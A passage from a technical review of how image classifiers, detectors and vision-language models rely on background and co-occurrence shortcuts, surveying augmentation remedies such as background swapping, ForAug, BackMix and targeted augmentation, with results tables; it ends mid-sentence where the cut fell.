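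About half of that average gain comes from two of the 20 categories, skis (24.2 points) and skateboards (19.5 points). The method did not perform well in a second test, on animal attributes such as "spots" or "long legs". Singh and colleagues had reported a rise from 18.5% to 29.1% for "long legs" and from 36.5% to 55.0% for "tree", but in the reproduction *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), both attributes scored slightly lower with the method than without it. Like reweighting, feature splitting needs some pictures that break the usual pairing.

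### Two shortcuts in one picture

Waterbirds has one planned shortcut, but real photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study that case. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted in the middle of a scene, with a second object to its right. The scene is either urban (such as an alley) or rural (such as a forest road), and the second object is also either urban (such as a fire hydrant) or rural (such as a cow).

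In training, the scene matches the car in 95% of pictures. The second object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the scene. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the scene matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often. The first column below shows accuracy with the combinations weighted as in training, and the others show how accuracy changes from that figure when one or both cues mislead. "Background" means the scenery without the second object.

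| | Accuracy on the training mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
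| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| Factual and counterfactual edits | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels for the background only, the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds shrank from about 15 points to 4, but the drop from misleading objects grew from 11 points to 27. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. Labels for both reduced all three drops but lowered accuracy on the training mix by 6 points.

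CutMix roughly tripled the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds. The rectangle it pastes into an image can completely cover the car or the second object but seldom covers the whole background, which may have made the background the most dependable cue.

Methods that look for shortcuts on their own can switch from correcting mainly for one to correcting mainly for the other. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. When the first network made one pass through the data, the final loss was 8.1 points for backgrounds and 13.3 for objects. After two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3. Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which a network learns the cues in ordinary training. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After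 two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore point mainly to the background after one pass, and much more to the object after two.

The evidence for a trade-off in ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the model's last layer on images with replaced backgrounds. The background gap narrowed from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that 6-point increase represents just three pictures. Across all classes, the accuracy lost when the watermark was added fell slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

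Li and colleagues' own remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, edits the training images in a different way for each known shortcut and trains a separate last layer on each kind of edit, with the earlier layers shared. On UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds and second objects between classes. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but somebody must know which shortcuts exist and how to edit the images for each one.

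### Why fixing one shortcut can hurt

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical account of the trade-off. Suppose each cue $j$ agrees with the label with probability $\rho_j$, independently of the other cues once the label is given. A linear classifier trained on plenty of such data weighs each cue by

$$s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j},$$

and the core feature by an $s_{\text{core}}$ of the same form. When the core feature points to the right class, the classifier is correct if

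$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \text{ agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j \text{ misleads}} s_j > 0.$$

Randomising a cue during training, for instance by giving every car a random background, removes its term from the sum. Take two shortcuts that are each right 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, and suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time. The weights are then 2.9 for each shortcut and 2.2 for the shape, which gives these totals:

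| | No remedy | Random backgrounds | Random backgrounds and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Misleading background | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Misleading object | 2.2 | **−0.7** | 2.2 |
| Both cues mislead | **−3.7** | **−0.7** | 2.2 |

A classifier trained without any remedy correctly identifies a truck beside a fire hydrant as long as the truck is on a forest road, because the road offsets the hydrant's misleading influence. Training with random backgrounds removes the road's influence, so the classifier gets the truck wrong.

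In Alavi's model, the weight of the second object never changes, and accuracy falls only because a helpful cue is gone. The larger loss from misleading objects in UrbanCars is therefore not enough to show that a network relies more on the remaining shortcut, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst combination never falls as training randomises more shortcuts, and that it is enough to randomise the strongest ones until the core feature outweighs the rest combined. The Group DRO results fit this, since the loss when both cues misled shrank from 69 points to about 55 even with labels for only one shortcut.

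The proof covers linear classifiers, but the same pattern appeared in deep networks. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which a watermark also predicts the type of bird. Randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

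On a rebuilt UrbanCars, replacing the background and the second object at random in every training picture removed nearly all the losses. The remaining losses were 0.5 points with misleading backgrounds and 2.1 with misleading objects. When both were misleading, accuracy was slightly higher than on the training mix. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO with both kinds of label. This is close to a best case, because Alavi had every picture as separate layers that could be swapped without errors, and the test pictures were composites of the same kind.

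With an automatic image editor, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0%. The editor rarely damaged the main object, but in Alavi's checks only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background. Edits that damage the object can substantially lower accuracy while other shortcuts remain. In the Waterbirds experiment with random backgrounds only, Alavi replaced the bird with one from the other class in 5% of the training images but kept the old label, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

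Protecting a model against some shortcuts doesn't protect it against the others. Alavi added eight artificial marks, such as tints and borders, to pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a model can pass every test for known shortcuts while relying on an unknown one.

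### Detectors on changed backgrounds

An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever a written phrase describes, including kinds of object not labelled in its training data. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make two such detectors, GLIP and FIBER, less dependent on the scene. They cut the labelled objects out of each training picture and pasted them onto several backgrounds from Stable Diffusion, showing seasons, skies and landscapes. They also added a loss that makes the network's features for each category more similar across backgrounds and less similar to those of other categories.

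They tested the detectors on D³, a benchmark of photographs with written descriptions, and on an extended version that adds three copies of each photograph with new backgrounds. The scores are average precision, in percent:

| | Original D³ | With changed backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 19.1 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| GLIP with consistency training | 30.0 | 29.6 | 0.4 |
| FIBER | 22.7 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
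| FIBER with consistency training | 37.6 | 33.1 | 4.5 |

Both detectors became much more accurate, but only GLIP became less sensitive to the background. After the training, FIBER still lost about 12% of its score on the extended benchmark, about the same share as before.

Training on the new pictures without the additional loss raised the original D³ score to 23.2 for GLIP and 29.1 for FIBER, so about two fifths of the improvement comes from the pictures and the rest from the loss. The baselines are the published detectors without the extra round of training, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

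The method does little to separate objects that often appear together. If a picture contains several kinds of object, all of them move to the new background together, so a skier still appears with skis. Li, Wu and colleagues do paste other kinds of object into pictures that contain only one kind, but they didn't test how much this weakens the correlations between objects.

### Reporting objects that are not there

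Vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, often mention objects that are absent. One cause of this "object hallucination" is that some objects often appear together in training data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object in each of 500 COCO training images with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered "no" for 49% of the covered objects. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2-VL scored 94% with 2 billion parameters and 64% with 72 billion.

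Covering an object with a black patch is an imperfect way to remove it, since a person might also guess that a patch beside a keyboard hides a mouse. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) avoids this problem by filling the hole with plausible scenery. Li, Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence that objects which often appear together influence the model. When a picture contained a remote control, the model gave higher scores to the absent "TV" and "laptop" than to absent objects that seldom appear with one. The model's internal activations often contained the information needed for the right answer. Simple classifiers trained on them correctly detected an object's absence in about 95% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in about 81%.

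Several groups have tried to correct this through the training data. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, reduced hallucination by discarding training examples likely to encourage it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) instead describes a method that takes a correct description, inserts an object that isn't in the image but often appears with the objects that are, and trains the model to prefer the original.

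Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, edit the pictures, much as Shetty and colleagues did:

1. Detect an object in a photograph and mask it, repeating until the detector no longer finds it.
2. Have the model describe the masked picture ten times, and keep the picture if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
3. Collect pairs of sentences that continue the same description, one mentioning only objects that the detector can find ($y^+$) and one mentioning an absent object ($y^-$).
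4. Train the model to prefer the first sentence.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, an existing training method with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, v')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, v')}\right),$$

where $v'$ is the masked picture, $x$ the prompt and the description so far, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the correct sentence becomes more probable, relative to the original model, and the false one less so. The kitchen around a missing sink stays the same, so the model has to learn that a kitchen alone is not enough evidence for a sink.

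Yang and colleagues tested this on about 800 masked pictures made from other photographs. The figures are the percentages of answers or descriptions that claimed the missing object was there. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also trains on pairs of sentences.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With SENTINEL | With masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the object | 52.2% | 38.3% | 28.1% |
| Describing the picture | 68.6% | 38.8% | 18.8% |

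For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 69.5% to 43.8% for questions and from 67.9% to 17.5% for descriptions. The starting rates are high because the test contains only pictures that had fooled all the models used to select them, including LLaVA-1.5.

On an existing benchmark of ordinary photographs, the share of the 7B model's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. SENTINEL had already reached 5.5%, so masked pictures add little on this benchmark. They help mainly in scenes where an expected object is missing.

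Yang and colleagues reduced the two rates on masked pictures further, to 13.5% and 8.6%, by adding pairs of original and masked pictures to SENTINEL's training data. These pairs train the model to assign a description a lower probability when the object is masked. Accuracy on a general question-answering test fell from 78.4% with SENTINEL alone to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues think this happened because the training also lowers the probability of the parts of each description that are still true without the object, which makes the model less likely to give details.

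## Do the gains hold outside purpose-built tests?

The largest gains so far come from datasets built to pair objects with particular settings in training and break the pairing at test time. In ordinary photographs, the background usually suggests the right class. Xiao and colleagues found that in only about 3% of unedited ImageNet-9 photographs, their network gave the wrong answer suggested by the background but could recognise the same object on random scenery. For about 35% of the photographs, it needed the background to answer correctly, so a network that ignored backgrounds could lose accuracy on such a collection.

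### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of ImageNet-9 with 5,045 pictures per class, and on a larger set of unedited photographs from the same nine classes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training pictures | Unedited photographs | Objects on own-class backgrounds | Objects on random backgrounds | Backgrounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
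| Unedited photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Objects on own-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Four times as many unedited photographs | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

Training on random backgrounds reduced the background gap from 20.2 points to about zero, but accuracy on unedited photographs fell by 12.7 points. Accuracy also fell by 10.9 points after training on own-class backgrounds, which remain informative, so most of the loss is probably not due to ignoring context. Rough cut-outs and other traces of editing are a more likely cause.

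The network trained on more photographs was more accurate than the one trained with random backgrounds, even when objects appeared on random backgrounds (75.6% against 71.5%), but it had a larger background gap, at 14.3 points. The comparison does not show what random backgrounds would have added to the larger training set.

The new backgrounds have to be chosen at random, not just taken from a different class. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects whose background always came from the next class in the list. It scored 78.1% on such images, 48.5% on objects with backgrounds from their own class, and 8.2% on backgrounds alone, which is below chance. The network evidently still used backgrounds as a shortcut, but had learned to associate each one with the previous class in the list.

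### Searching for the worst background

Xiao and colleagues found a misleading background for 87.5% of objects. They counted an object if they found even one such background, so the figure rises with the number of backgrounds tried. If they searched the 450 test backgrounds from each of the other eight classes, they had 3,600 backgrounds to try for each object.

A few backgrounds cause most of the errors. All the insect backgrounds together misled the network on 67% of the non-insect objects, and the most effective one alone misled it on 52%. An adversary who can choose the background therefore doesn't need a new search for every object. The same backgrounds may also work against other networks. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) combines eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, and reports that a pairing that is hard for one classifier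 is also hard for others and on new images.

### Changing backgrounds in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on photographs without labels. Many methods make two altered views of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and train the network to represent both views similarly. Two crops of a photograph of a dog on a beach usually both show sand, so the network can match them without learning anything about the dog.

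Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tested three ways of removing this shortcut:

- Background removal paints everything around the object a random shade of grey.
- Random replacement uses the background of another photograph in the same batch.
- Background swapping gives the two views different random backgrounds and adds a picture of something else on the background of the first view.

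They found the objects with a saliency detector that they trained without human labels. Editing between 10% and 30% of the views generally worked best.

Background swapping needs a method that uses negatives, which are views of other photographs that the network must tell apart from the first view. MoCo-v2 is such a method and keeps 65,536 of them. For a first view $x$ with object mask $m$, and a random other photograph $r$, the extra negative is

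$$x^- = m \odot r + (1-m) \odot x.$$

It keeps the background of $x$ and fills the object's outline with pixels from $r$. If $q$, $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's representations of the first view, the second view and a negative, the loss has the same form as the matched-view loss of Yadav and colleagues, with an extra term for the matching background:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{q \cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q \cdot k^+/\tau} + e^{q \cdot k^-_{\text{bg}}/\tau} + \sum_{k^- \in Q} e^{q \cdot k^-/\tau}},$$

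where $k^-_{\text{bg}}$ represents the negative with the matching background, $Q$ contains the others, and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose the first view shows a dog on a beach, the second shows the same dog in a forest, and the extra negative shows part of a car on the beach. A network that matches pictures by scenery gives the beach pictures similar representations, which raises the loss. Each negative influences the training step in proportion to $e^{q \cdot k^-/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.2$, a negative with a similarity of 0.9 therefore has 90 times the influence of one with a similarity of 0.

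Ryali and colleagues found that each component improved accuracy on ImageNet, which they measured by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear classifier to its output. MoCo-v2 scored 67.7% without background changes, about 68.3% with random backgrounds in one of the two views, 69.1% with random backgrounds in both, and 69.7% with the matching negative as well.

They also tested BYOL and SwAV, two methods that can't use swapping because they have no negatives. The table shows accuracy in percent after the shorter of two training schedules. ObjectNet is the collection of commissioned photographs of household objects, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified.

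| | MoCo-v2 | With swapping | BYOL | With random backgrounds | SwAV | With random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.7 | 69.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-9, own-class backgrounds | 81.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 70.7 | 84.1 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| ObjectNet | 14.4 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

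MoCo-v2 gained 13.4 points on random backgrounds and 6.1 points on backgrounds from the object's own class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better general recognition or familiarity with pasted objects. The remaining 7.3 points are the reduction in the background gap, from 11.1 to 3.8. The gap shrank much less for BYOL (6.6 to 4.6) and SwAV (10.9 to 9.3), which suggests that penalising attention to the background works better than making the background uninformative.

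The gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are smaller, but the models' familiarity with edited images can't explain them, because those photographs contain no pasted objects. Backgrounds seem to be a minor part of what makes ImageNet-A hard. When Ryali and colleagues blanked out its backgrounds, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select the photographs rose only from 0% to 2.8%, though the saliency detector used to locate the objects may also have missed some of them.

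### Null results and a loss

When networks were trained with labels, the same changes barely improved accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 76.4%. Removing or replacing backgrounds in 10% to 30% of the training pictures gave scores between 76.4% and 76.6%, and editing half of them lowered accuracy to about 76%. Training for 300 passes through the data instead of 90 didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning the network on unedited pictures afterwards.

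RotNet, an older self-supervised method, didn't benefit either. It rotates photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the rotation. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 36.1% without background changes and no higher with them. Ryali and colleagues suggest that background changes help mainly when training compares pictures with one another, because a shared background can then make two views look alike. Random replacement also leaves RotNet's shortcut in place, because the new background rotates with the object and the network can still use the sky to tell which way is up.

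That explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of training, because two crops of one photograph nearly always share a background, whereas photographs of one class only tend to have similar backgrounds. But the null result comes from ImageNet's own test photographs, where backgrounds are mostly helpful. A supervised network could come to rely less on backgrounds without scoring any higher on those photographs.

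On Places-205, where the label is the scene itself, the changes lowered accuracy. MoCo-v2 fell from 28.7% to 25.8% with swapping, BYOL from 44.5% to 42.1% with random backgrounds, and SwAV from 49.6% to 48.1%.

### Gains with labels after all

Nauen, Moser and colleagues report much larger gains from supervised training with *ForAug*. The November 2025 version of the paper reports gains of up to 4.5 points on ImageNet, and a later revision reports up to 6.0 because it adds a weaker baseline. Besides changing the background, the method pastes each object at a random position and varies its size. It also mixes in unedited photographs, whose share grows during training.

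| Accuracy on ImageNet | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| ViT-L | 75.3% | 79.8% |
| DeiT-S | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| DeiT-B | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| DeiT-L | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Swin-S | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4% | 80.4% |

S, B and L stand for small, base and large vision transformers. ViT and DeiT have the same architecture here, but DeiT was trained with heavier augmentation, including both mixup and CutMix. Swin is another transformer.

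For the ResNet-50, the gains were similar in the two studies. ForAug added 0.5 points, and Ryali and colleagues' best setting added 0.2. Training length doesn't explain the rest of the difference between the studies, since both teams trained for 300 epochs.

The large gains occur in transformers that seem to be overfitting. Without ForAug, larger ViTs were less accurate than smaller ones. Heavier augmentation raised the accuracy of all three sizes, and ForAug then no longer improved the small and base models. The amount of training data also matters. A ResNet-50 gained 3.2 points on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million. So ForAug appears to help largely by adding variety to the training data, whether or not context was the problem.

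### What produces the extra accuracy

Nauen and colleagues also started from simple copy-paste, which puts a cut-out object onto another complete photograph, and added the parts of ForAug one by one. They used a ViT-S, which scores 79.1% on ImageNet without pasting.

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Simple copy-paste, labelled by the pasted object | 31.6% |
| Adding variation in object size | 43.0% |
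| Adding infilled backgrounds | 68.7% |
| Adding unedited photographs | 81.2% |
| Adding smoother edges and dropping mostly infilled backgrounds | 81.4% |

Simple copy-paste does badly because the original object stays in the picture. For example, a cat pasted onto a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat" even though the dog is still visible. Infilling added 25.7 points by removing the original object. On Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer compared fillings that all removed the bird, and found that even a crude one worked nearly as well as a realistic one. Removing the original object evidently matters more than how realistic the filling looks.

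Without unedited photographs, accuracy was still 10 points lower than with ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained only on composites. A network seems to need some training pictures without pasted edges, because ordinary test photographs have none. The size of each step in the table depends on the order in which Nauen and colleagues added the parts, so unedited photographs could have added more or less than 12.5 points in a different order.

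To separate broken correlations from added variety, they varied where the backgrounds came from. With backgrounds from the object's own class, the ViT-S reached 80.7%, and with backgrounds from all classes it reached 81.4%. About 1.6 of the 2.3 points therefore came without breaking the link between class and background. On TinyImageNet the accuracies were as follows:

- 68.3% with ordinary training
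- 69.9% with each object moved and resized on its own infilled background
- 75.5% with other backgrounds from the same class
- 77.5% with backgrounds from any class

Breaking the link between objects and their contexts accounts for 2.0 of the 9.2 points gained. Even so, restricting objects to plausible settings would have lowered accuracy.

Nauen and colleagues also compared pasting with generating, which the studies of generated settings had not done. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they tested ForAug against AGA, which pastes real objects onto backgrounds that a diffusion model generates from text prompts. With the same number of training steps, a ResNet-50 scored 91.7% with ForAug and 89.8% with AGA, while a ViT-S scored 80.9% with ForAug and 80.5% with AGA. Preparing the images took 2.5 GPU hours for ForAug and about 100 for AGA. Nauen and colleagues chose AGA's training settings themselves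 because its developers hadn't published any.

ForAug helped more on shifted data than on ImageNet itself. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, the ViT-B rose from 38.4% to 48.7% and the ResNet-50 from 40.5% to 43.7%. The ViT-B also gained 16.0 points on ImageNet-A and 11.2 on ImageNet-C, whose pictures have noise, blur and similar defects. The ImageNet-C gain is further evidence of a general benefit, because that test leaves every object in its original setting. The DeiT-S improved by less than a point on ImageNet-R and got slightly worse on several of the other tests.

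### Small and off-centre objects

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, estimate that the labelled object fills about half of an average ImageNet picture. A photograph with an unusual setting may also show the object smaller or off-centre, so a drop in accuracy can come from size or position as well as context.

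Fatima and colleagues varied all three. They cut out the annotated box around each object, resized it and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of an infilled background, either the object's own or a random one. ConvNeXt-Base, a strong convolutional network, gave these results:

| Share of the picture that the object fills | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
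|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

A random background lowered performance by 12 points for the largest objects and 39 points for the smallest. The object's size had a much stronger effect than its position. The network apparently relies more on the scene when the object contains little visual evidence.

Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't guarantee better results here. A ResNet-50 trained with automatic augmentation, random erasing, mixup and CutMix beat a plainly trained one by 4 points on ImageNet. But it scored 20.0% on medium-sized objects in the corner of a random background, compared with 27.4% for the plain network.

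Fine-tuning on equal numbers of composites of every kind largely removed the weakness. A ResNet-50's score on the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the pasted box has visible edges and a network can learn to focus on the region inside them.

*ForAug* includes results on the same kind of composites, here with centred objects that fill 14% of the picture:

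| | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 51.5% | 27.3% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B with ForAug | 65.3% | 47.6% | 17.7 |
| DeiT-S | 62.8% | 37.1% | 25.7 |
| DeiT-S with ForAug | 62.1% | 41.6% | 20.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 44.4% | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 with ForAug | 68.5% | 48.5% | 20.0 |

ForAug left the DeiT-S's ImageNet accuracy unchanged but made the model less dependent on the background, so a null result on ImageNet does not prove that the training had no effect. The ResNet-50 became better at recognising small objects on either background, but its dependence on the background hardly changed.

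Nauen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses, relative to its accuracy on centred objects, when the object moves to another cell of a three-by-three grid. ForAug reduced this loss from 24.0% to 16.4% for the ResNet-50 and from 23.2% to 16.9% for the ViT-B, but not for the DeiT-S, where it went from 18.9% to 19.5%.

### Heart ultrasound from other hospitals

Medical images can offer a cleaner test, because it is sometimes obvious which part of the picture should not matter. An ultrasound picture of the heart fills a wedge-shaped sector on a black screen. The machine prints text and measurements around the sector. These can differ between manufacturers, operators and views of the heart, and the text sometimes names the view.

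Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to distinguish four standard views. Their method, *BackMix* (unrelated to the method of the same name for detecting unfamiliar inputs), cuts out the sector and pastes it onto the surroundings of another training picture. Roder and Schweighofer point out that infilling is trivial because the hole only has to be black. The training set was 14,569 pictures from one medical centre in Boston, and the outside test pictures came from 18 sites in 15 countries.

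| Accuracy | Same centre | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| Black surroundings | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% |

BackMix lost 0.8 points at the original centre in Boston and gained 3.7 at other sites. CutMix would have looked better in a test at the original centre alone. Blacking out the surroundings during training helped less, probably because the test pictures still contained text and the network had never learned to ignore it. The pictures differed in more than text, since those from other sites came from healthy volunteers and those from Boston came from routine care. That may explain why BackMix still did 4.5 points worse at the other sites.

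The method needs few masks. With sector outlines for 5% of the training pictures, accuracy at the other sites was 90.8%. It was 91.4% when the edited pictures also got about twice the weight of the others, but that difference is about as large as the variation from choosing a different 5%.

### Background reliance in CLIP-type models

CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned web images, a far more varied collection than ImageNet. The usual test of its reliance on backgrounds is CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes as photographs of animals in typical habitats and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do worse on the unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a drop of more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study.

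Not all of that difference comes from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that CounterAnimal uses CLIP's own accuracy to divide its photographs into easy and hard sets. Photographs that CLIP gets wrong for any reason, such as confusion between similar species, can therefore end up in the hard set. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* supports the objection with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object with a mask before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models, the differences stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without OCCAM, so something other than the background must account for most of them.

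Tests that alter the picture show some reliance on the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the background features of loggerhead turtle photographs. Accuracy fell by 74 points for a ResNet-50, 54 for a CLIP model and 31 for a vision transformer of the same size as the CLIP model, but this result covers only one class. Fatima and colleagues tested a vision transformer trained on CLIP's data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its accuracy on the smallest centred objects was 44.8% with their original background and 7.2% with a random one, which is no better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The fine-tuning may have brought some of this reliance back.

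More favourably, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models were more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers when class names were ambiguous or when a picture contained misleading text. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found another weakness, a bias towards the centre of the picture across the CLIP family.

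Directing CLIP to the object helps moderately on ordinary photographs. *LAS-CLIP* (2026) steers the attention of CLIP's image encoder toward the object. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, this raises accuracy from 66.5% to 69.9% for a base-sized model and from 73.5% to 77.6% for a large one. MaskAdaptedCLIP, which edits the pixels instead, reached only 57.9% with the base-sized model.

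Training CLIP to ignore backgrounds altogether causes larger losses on other tasks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes CLIP's representations nearly independent of the background. The model got better at recognizing birds, but its ability to classify scenes and other objects in the Places365 collection collapsed. Ryali and colleagues measured scene-recognition losses of only a few points, perhaps because they edited a minority of the training views and fitted a new classifier for the scenes.

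## When is context worth keeping?

Context is worth keeping if it still predicts the label in new places. Wild elephants live in Kenyan savannas but not in Guatemalan forests, so the scenery in a wildlife photograph helps to identify the animal, and it will help just as much at new cameras. A network trained to ignore scenery loses this evidence, much as networks trained on changed backgrounds got worse at recognising scenes. But the background also includes details that are useful at only one camera, such as a leaning tree, and a network that relies on them will fail elsewhere.

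### Four kinds of feature

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) classifies features by whether they differ between domains and whether they predict the label in new domains. A domain is a data source with its own characteristics, in this case one camera.

| | Similar in every domain | Different from domain to domain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label in new domains | the animal | the habitat |
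| Doesn't predict it | the direction the animal faces | the tree beside the camera |

They then distinguish three kinds of augmentation by what each one randomises:

- Generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, changes only features like the direction the animal faces.
- Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including the habitat. Pasting animals onto any available background is an example.
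- Targeted augmentation randomises the local details and keeps the habitat.

For wildlife photographs, the targeted version cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty frame from a training camera that has also recorded that species. It can move an elephant from one savanna camera to another, but never to one in the Guatemalan forest. It uses the list of species seen at each camera instead of habitat labels.

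### Why a few domains make spurious details look useful

Suppose all the training photographs come from two cameras, one in a savanna beside a leaning tree and one in a forest beside a boulder. The tree then predicts elephants as well as the savanna does. Because the tree is in every savanna photograph, only photographs from more cameras can separate the tree from the savanna. With hundreds of local details and few cameras, some combination of details will match the habitat by chance.

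Gao and colleagues make this precise with a linear model. Each domain has habitat attributes $\mu_{\text{rob}}$ and spurious attributes $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, all drawn independently with variance $\tau^2$. Each image shows its domain's attributes with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the object and the habitat:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{rob}}^\top \mu_{\text{rob}} + \varepsilon.$$

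The variance ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ is high when images from one domain resemble each other much more than they resemble images from elsewhere.

With $D$ training domains and unlimited images from each, least squares gives the domain-dependent features the weights

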